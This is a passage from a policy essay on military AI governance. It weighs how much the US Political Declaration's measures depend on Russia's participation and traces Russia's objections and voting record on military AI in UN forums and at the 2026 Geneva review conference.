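| B. Keep use lawful, for example through legal reviews | Helps it meet duties it already has | Partly: civilians facing Russian weapons benefit only if Russia does the same |
| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Makes someone senior answerable for the riskiest projects | No |
| D. Reduce unintended bias | Removes some systematic errors | No |
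| E. Take appropriate care | Prevents accidents | No |
| F. Let its own defence staff audit development | Makes faults easier to trace | No |
| G. Train users and approvers | Makes them less likely to act on a wrong output | Partly: in a crisis, mistakes by Russian officers are dangerous too |
| H. Define each system's use | Stops forces using software for jobs it was not built for | No |
| I. Test throughout a system's life | Prevents failures in combat | Partly: a rival that tests less may field weapons sooner |
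| J. Build in safeguards | Limits the damage from a malfunction | Partly: some safeguards make a weapon easier to defeat |

Six of the ten measures hardly depend on Russia, and none depends on it entirely. So the prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of most of the Declaration. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by abandoning restraint, but an army gains nothing by leaving its officers untrained or its software without a defined purpose. Dean's example was a military that buys an AI application and then uses it for something its designers never intended, which endangers that military first.

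Testing is a closer case. A state would want to do a good deal of testing whatever Russia did, because a weapon that misses its targets or hits friendly troops is no advantage, even if it arrives early. The dilemma applies to the last stage of testing, when further months of trials would catch only rare faults and a rival is already using a similar weapon at the front. The measure calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing, which leaves each government to decide when to stop.

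An operator needs a radio link to call off a drone in flight, and an enemy can jam that link. The Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack had no antennas, so the Ukrainians had no control signal to jam. An army that insists on remote shutdown while its opponent does not may lose more drones. The November wording eases this problem because a state can choose other safeguards. Steene and Jenks mention automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which need no human signal. But the looser wording also allows a government to drop remote shutdown altogether.

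The critics' best point is that the Declaration does little to protect its endorsers from Russia. If Ukraine follows all ten measures, its own weapons should be safer and more accurate, but its civilians will be no safer from a Russian drone that picks its own target, except perhaps if good practice among the endorsers helps them build better defences.

Negotiators removed or trimmed the parts of the February text that depended most on Russia's participation. A state that keeps human control of its nuclear weapons guards against an accidental launch of its own missiles, but the other side's missiles are just as dangerous. Restraint on exports is even less effective if other sellers don't join, because a buyer who dislikes one seller's conditions can go to another. The United States gave up the nuclear sentence and the reference to exports, and the resulting text works reasonably well without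 Russia, largely because it no longer covers the problems that Russia would have to help solve.

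## Russia's objections and its record in UN forums

Russia set out its objections to the REAIM summits in four documents between 2025 and June 2026: its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report, a speech by the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov, an explanation of its vote against the second UN resolution on military AI, and a working paper. Russia does not name the US Political Declaration in any of them, but it rejects the idea of responsible use on which the Declaration is based, and much of its argument therefore applies to the Declaration too.

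Russia says it is willing to discuss military AI, but it wants to do so in forums that decide by consensus, and it sees no need for new rules. Its record in the UN is the best available evidence of what might have happened if the REAIM hosts had invited it.

### The complaint about exclusion

In its 2025 contribution, the Russian Federation called the summits "non-inclusive", "destructive" and the work of "a group of Western States". In October, Vorontsov (2025) told the First Committee in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that the organisers wanted other countries to approve arrangements made "behind closed doors". He also complained that reports from expert bodies were biased, probably meaning the Global Commission's report, published a month earlier.

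Some of Russia's objections are exaggerated. Nearly half of UN members attended the Seoul summit, and its hosts were not all Western, yet both documents describe talks held without the great majority of members. The central complaint is still fair, because the hosts left out a country whose army uses AI in combat.

When the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN, they proposed separate resolutions rather than asking the General Assembly to approve the summit texts. In 2025 the Dutch delegate said they had held open consultations on the second resolution and did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

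### Who decides what is responsible

Russia's strongest objection is about the word "responsible". In its June 2026 working paper, it said the standards do not make clear "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state meets them. Russia is correct about both the REAIM texts and the US Political Declaration, which leave each government to judge itself.

Russia's own proposal would also leave other governments with no agreed basis for saying that a state had too little control over its weapons, because it lets each state choose its own forms of human control.

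Russia also wants to keep terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability" out of the debate, on the grounds that they have no legal meaning. Yet in the same 2025 contribution, Russia put "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first in its list of ways to exercise control. It recommended testing systems at every stage of their life cycle, training operators and letting an operator stop a mission in an emergency, which all resemble measures in the US Political Declaration. It also held the official who orders the use of a system responsible for that use. Russian and Western advice to engineers and officers therefore overlaps a good deal, at least on paper. Russia and Western states disagree much more about who may turn that advice into an international standard.

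In June 2026 Russia went further and accused the concept's supporters of wanting "complete freedom of action" for themselves while holding back technology in "undesirable" countries. Iran had similarly warned in the First Committee against a monopoly by a few states. The criticism has some merit, since Washington gave up little by issuing the Declaration. But neither the Declaration nor the REAIM texts restrict anyone's access to technology. The United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, also declined to endorse the third REAIM text, which would be hard to explain if such texts mainly protected their lead.

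### Whether existing law is enough

Vorontsov said there were "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. He pointed out that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be legal. He is right that these rules apply, since an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers is illegal whether a person or a program chose the target.

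It is harder to say what the general rules require of a particular machine, such as how long a drone may search for targets after its operator loses contact with it. Russia partly conceded this in the working paper, calling a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies to military AI a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. It also said that states were at the very beginning of their discussions. If both statements are true, existing law is not enough until states agree on how to interpret it.

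As Russia notes, Article 36 does not explain how to carry out a weapons review or oblige a state to share the results. Russia regards this as useful flexibility, but it means other governments have to rely on a state's own statement that its weapons passed.

### Russia's preferred forums

Russia wants to discuss military AI in the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission, and describes both as inclusive. All UN members can discuss disarmament and make recommendations in the Commission, but only 128 countries have ratified the treaty under which the GGE meets, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both forums decide by consensus.

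Russia has opposed a forum that would have included more states. In November 2024 it voted against a General Assembly resolution that proposed consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where every UN member has a mission. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the sponsors of starting a parallel track "with engagement of new participants" under the pretext of inclusivity. Russia argued correctly that the GGE was already open to states outside the treaty, so exclusion is a poor explanation for its vote.

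Russia opposed creating a new working group on military AI, in part because of the cost, but it has supported new forums on information security, which covers matters such as cyberattacks. Vorontsov said with pride that Russia had initiated a UN working group on information security, and he welcomed a permanent successor that would decide by consensus. He said Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements there. So Russia accepts new forums and even new law when it has helped to set the agenda and can block a decision.

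### The votes in the General Assembly

Neither consensus nor an invitation was an issue in the General Assembly, where Russia could vote and propose changes like any other member.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Against | For |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
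| Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |
| Russian draft on non-military AI, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Sponsor | Objected |

Resolution 80/58 set up the three days of talks in Geneva, open to every UN member and to researchers, companies and campaigners. When the First Committee voted on the draft on November 6, 2025, Russia objected that it promoted an exclusively Western approach, exaggerated the risks of AI and wrongly brought in human rights law. Russia also said the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no cost.

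Other states shared parts of the first objection. Belarus, which abstained, complained that the draft left key concepts undefined. India (2025) abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, but it voted for the resolution as a whole. Russia's planned votes on individual paragraphs were milder than its speech. It objected specifically to two paragraphs because they promoted the summits, but announced that it would abstain on both, and no state voted against either.

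The argument about cost is much weaker. The Secretariat estimated that the talks would cost about $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents. On the same morning, the committee approved the new information security body without a vote, after Russia had urged every member to support it. Secretariat estimates for that body, as reported by UN Transcripts, total nearly $1 million for 2026. A permanent body will cost more than three days of talks, but the UN's money troubles evidently do not stop Russia from backing a forum it wants.

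Russia's worry about duplication was more reasonable. The Disarmament Commission already had an item on emerging technologies, and Russia thought the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons had mostly repeated familiar positions. But the Commission makes recommendations only by consensus, whereas the UN's disarmament office would write the summary of the Geneva talks. Russia complained that the draft did not explain who would approve that summary.

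The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing Resolution 80/58, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States objected to the UN's role, while Russia wants the discussion held in the UN but rejects responsible use as the standard.

Both also voted against resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France and the United Kingdom did too, according to the United Nations, although they and the United States had already promised to leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to humans. Russia's vote is therefore poor evidence that it wants machines to make those decisions.

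### The June 2026 talks and the next resolutions

Russia voted against the Geneva talks but attended them, while the United States did not attend. The Arms Control Association reported that the Russian representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", though most participants thought further consultations would be useful. A year earlier, Russia had likewise voted against resolution 79/239 and then accepted the resolution's invitation to submit its views.

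In its working paper for the talks, Russia suggested subjects it would be willing to discuss, including autonomy in the use of force, AI systems that directly support combat, and measures to build confidence between states. It also said that states could voluntarily share good practice in reviewing the legality of weapons, though it has not shown how much it would reveal. Governments at the A Coruña summit made a similar proposal.

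On October 30, 2026, the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). However Russia voted, at most 22 of the UN's 193 members opposed the text, abstained or missed the vote. That autumn's resolution on autonomous weapons had nearly as much support, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Russia has been unable to stop the Assembly from taking up either subject or to persuade many governments to vote against the resolutions.

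### The review conference in Geneva

Vorontsov said in October 2025 that Russia expected the GGE, which works by consensus, to reach "substantive results" by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down and says both Russia and the United States weakened it.

The treaty's member states then met on November 16 for a five-day review conference. Russia delayed the opening in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Campaign groups and states outside the treaty take part as observers, so the dispute is hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier praise for the GGE's openness.

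Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Løvold writes that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Delegates also debated whether the new text should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, which should have suited Russia, since it thinks existing law is enough. On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the requirement that the result be legally binding. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument,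 including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "including prohibitions and restrictions".

The United States shares the blame for the result. Løvold says that it and Russia gradually weakened the text during the week, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak agreement to both. But in Løvold's account, Russia forced the last changes. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, Russia could not have accepted any text that included them.

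Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively, ABC News reported. States now have a mandate, which Russia accepted, to work on an instrument by 2028. But any party can still block the instrument, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought the conference had only put off the problem for another two years.

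### Russia's own AI resolution

A few days later, in late November, another UN committee approved a Russian draft on the governance of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union objected to the draft, but that the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, still passed it. Seventy-nine states voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

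The draft leaves out military uses. It supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a text for countries that want a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026), a report for Russian state television, says the draft is also meant to give developing countries wider access to AI. That appeal evidently won support, since far more countries voted for this draft than have ever voted with Russia against the resolutions on military AI.

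The vote also undermines Russia's insistence on consensus. In June it had argued that talks on military AI should build only on documents that all states support, and it gave resolution 79/239, which two states had voted against, as an example of one that did not qualify. Five months later Russia put its own draft to a vote, and it passed with 57 states against. Such votes are normal in the Assembly and Russia broke no rule, but its draft did not meet the standard it had applied to resolution 79/239.

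A smaller tension concerns human rights. The Russian draft says that states should protect them throughout the life of an AI system, but Russia considers it "counterproductive" to bring human rights law into talks on military AI. Russia can defend this more easily, because India also holds that humanitarian law, rather than human rights law, governs armed conflict.

### What including Russia would probably have changed

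Russia's effect on a meeting depends largely on whether it can block the result. It could do so at the review conference, where supporters of a treaty gave up nearly everything they wanted and got an agreement to keep talking. In the Assembly, the resolutions passed easily despite Russia's vote against them, and Russia then submitted papers setting out its position for other governments.

A REAIM summit is closer to the Assembly in this respect. If the hosts had invited Russia, it would probably have refused to endorse the text, much as China did in Seoul. The hosts might have weakened the text to try to win Russia's endorsement, since hosts like to announce a long list of endorsers. But unlike the diplomats in Geneva, they could have stopped making concessions at any time.

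Inviting Russia would probably have brought only modest benefits too. An invitation would have answered its complaint about exclusion but not its objections to the concept of responsible use and to new rules. Russia's resistance also began before its exclusion. In 2019, four years before the first REAIM summit, Russia opposed extra meeting days for the GGE. Exclusion may have hardened its position since then, but that effect is almost impossible to separate from the effects of the invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed.

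Still, the REAIM texts are much less demanding than the protocol Russia blocked in Geneva, and several of their recommendations resemble Russia's own advice on testing and training. Russia might accept some of the same content from a UN body that did not use the word "responsible". It has said it could accept an exchange of practice on weapons reviews. That exchange would be an easy way to test its willingness, since Russia would have to either describe how it reviews a weapon such as the Molniya or decline to do so in front of the other participants.
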